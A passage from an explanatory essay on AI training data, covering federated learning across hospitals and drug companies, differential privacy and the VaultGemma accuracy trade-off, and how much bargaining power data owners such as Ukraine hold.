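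The changed parameters can still reveal information. In 2019 researchers at MIT reconstructed pictures and sentences from the updates a model computed while training on them. Owners can mask their updates to keep the central computer from reading individual ones. Each pair of owners agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update then looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel out when the updates are added together.

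Models can lose very little accuracy from federated training. In a study of brain scans from ten institutions, published in 2020, a federated model was 99 per cent as good at outlining tumours as one trained on all the scans in one place. A larger study in 2022 trained a model across 71 hospitals and research centres, using scans from 6,314 patients. That model was 33 per cent better than one trained only on public scans at outlining the part of a tumour that surgeons could target. Brain scans look much the same everywhere, though. Averaging works less well when the owners' records differ a lot, because each copy of the model changes in a different direction between averages.

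Drug companies have used the method despite being direct rivals. From 2019 to 2022, ten of them trained models together in a project called MELLODDY, which covered more than 20 million molecules and over 2 billion laboratory measurements. They shared the main part of the network, but each company kept its final layers private, so its rivals couldn't see which biological effects it was studying. The project reported that the joint models were about 4 per cent better at telling active molecules from inactive ones, and that the range of molecules for which they gave confident predictions grew by about 10 per cent.

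Those are small gains for ten companies' data. A newer project addresses the trouble AlphaFold3 and similar models had with unfamiliar drug molecules. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began it in 2025, and Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined that October. The five companies planned to train OpenFold3, an openly available model of the same kind, on several thousand unpublished structures of proteins with small molecules attached. At around $100,000 per structure, measuring 3,000 of them would have cost about $300 million. The October announcement included no measured gain.

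Škrinjar and colleagues found that 25,000 extra public structures did not help Boltz-2 with unfamiliar combinations, so a few thousand private structures could help more only if they include pockets and molecules missing from the public archive. They plausibly do, since drug companies often measure one protein with hundreds of different molecules, but training on them could also produce a model that is extremely accurate for only a few proteins.

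### How much a model reveals about one record

A finished model may still reveal something about the people in its training data, even if the records never left their owners. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much. Take two collections of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain patient and the other doesn't. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it could produce,

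P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. If ε were 0, the patient's record would make no difference to the model at all. The other parameter, δ, is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

If a snooper thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain patient was in the training data, then, ignoring δ, studying a model with an ε of 2 could raise that estimate to 45 per cent at most. With an ε of 8 the limit is 99.7 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

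To achieve this, the training program works out how each record would change the parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the sum of the changes before applying it. Both steps make the model less accurate. In an early test on handwritten digits, in 2016, accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent to 97 per cent with an ε of 8, 95 per cent with an ε of 2 and 90 per cent with an ε of 0.5.

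The loss is greater for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from the start with an ε of 2. Google compared it with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size.

| Test | Gemma 3 | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 39.8% | 11.2% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 62.3% | 39.1% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 73.8% | 68.0% |

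The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. Google judged VaultGemma to be about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. It lost most on trivia, as one would expect, because the training program treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. The same problem would arise in fields with few records. Noise can hide one patient among millions with little effect on what the model learns, but hiding one among 200 patients with a rare disease would obscure most of what it could learn.

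The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma protects individual passages of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of 2 for each. If a secret appears in 100 passages, the limit for all of them together is an ε of 200, which is no protection.

Differential privacy therefore does little about competition, which was Davidson's first reason for refusal. It hides details specific to one record but preserves patterns shared by many. An insurer's most valuable knowledge is usually such a pattern, for example one found across thousands of false claims. To hide that pattern, the AI company would have to treat the insurer's entire archive as a single record, and the model would then learn almost nothing that only that insurer knew. Federated learning has a similar limit, since every participant receives the joint model. The drug companies accepted this because each expected to gain from the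 others' data.

### How much power the owners have

Reed thinks the holders of data have far more power than they realise and should use it. He suggests that Europe, which is unlikely to build the most advanced AI, is in a strong position because of its long record of science and industry. If he is right that AI must learn most skills from real work, AI companies will have to come to these owners for data.

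*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) likewise argues that whoever controls the inputs to AI controls AI. But it counts data as only one of those inputs, along with computing power, expertise and energy. Most owners of records have little of the other three, so in practice they have to deal with one of a few buyers.

AI companies may also know more about the value of the data than its owners do. In an economic model by He, Yang and Zhao (2026), an AI company can judge a dataset by training on it and seeing how much its AI improves, while the owner has only a rough idea of its quality. The best strategy for AI companies is to offer the same price for good and bad data and pick out the more valuable datasets, so owners of the best data are underpaid. Davidson worries instead that companies that own data will overvalue it and refuse reasonable offers. Both problems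 could block a sale, because an owner who suspects that the buyer knows more has good reason to refuse.

Owners have the most power when nobody else has similar data. Reed's example is Ukraine. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield drone video, according to Reuters. That is twice as long as NVIDIA's whole collection of human movement. In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allied countries and companies could train AI models on the country's battlefield data, including millions of labelled images. They would do so on a Ukrainian platform, without direct access to the sensitive databases. In return, Ukraine expected faster development of autonomous systems for its own forces.

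These terms leave Ukraine in a much better position than Spirit's creditors, who gave up the airline's archive for a single payment. Both armies in the war keep changing their equipment and tactics, so a model trained on last year's images soon needs new ones, which Ukraine can stop supplying. An airline's old emails also go out of date, but other airlines write similar ones every day.

Even Ukraine's data have gaps. A drone can learn from labelled images to recognise a tank under a camouflage net. But Reed's original example was finding out which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most, and for that someone would still have to build them and try them at the front.
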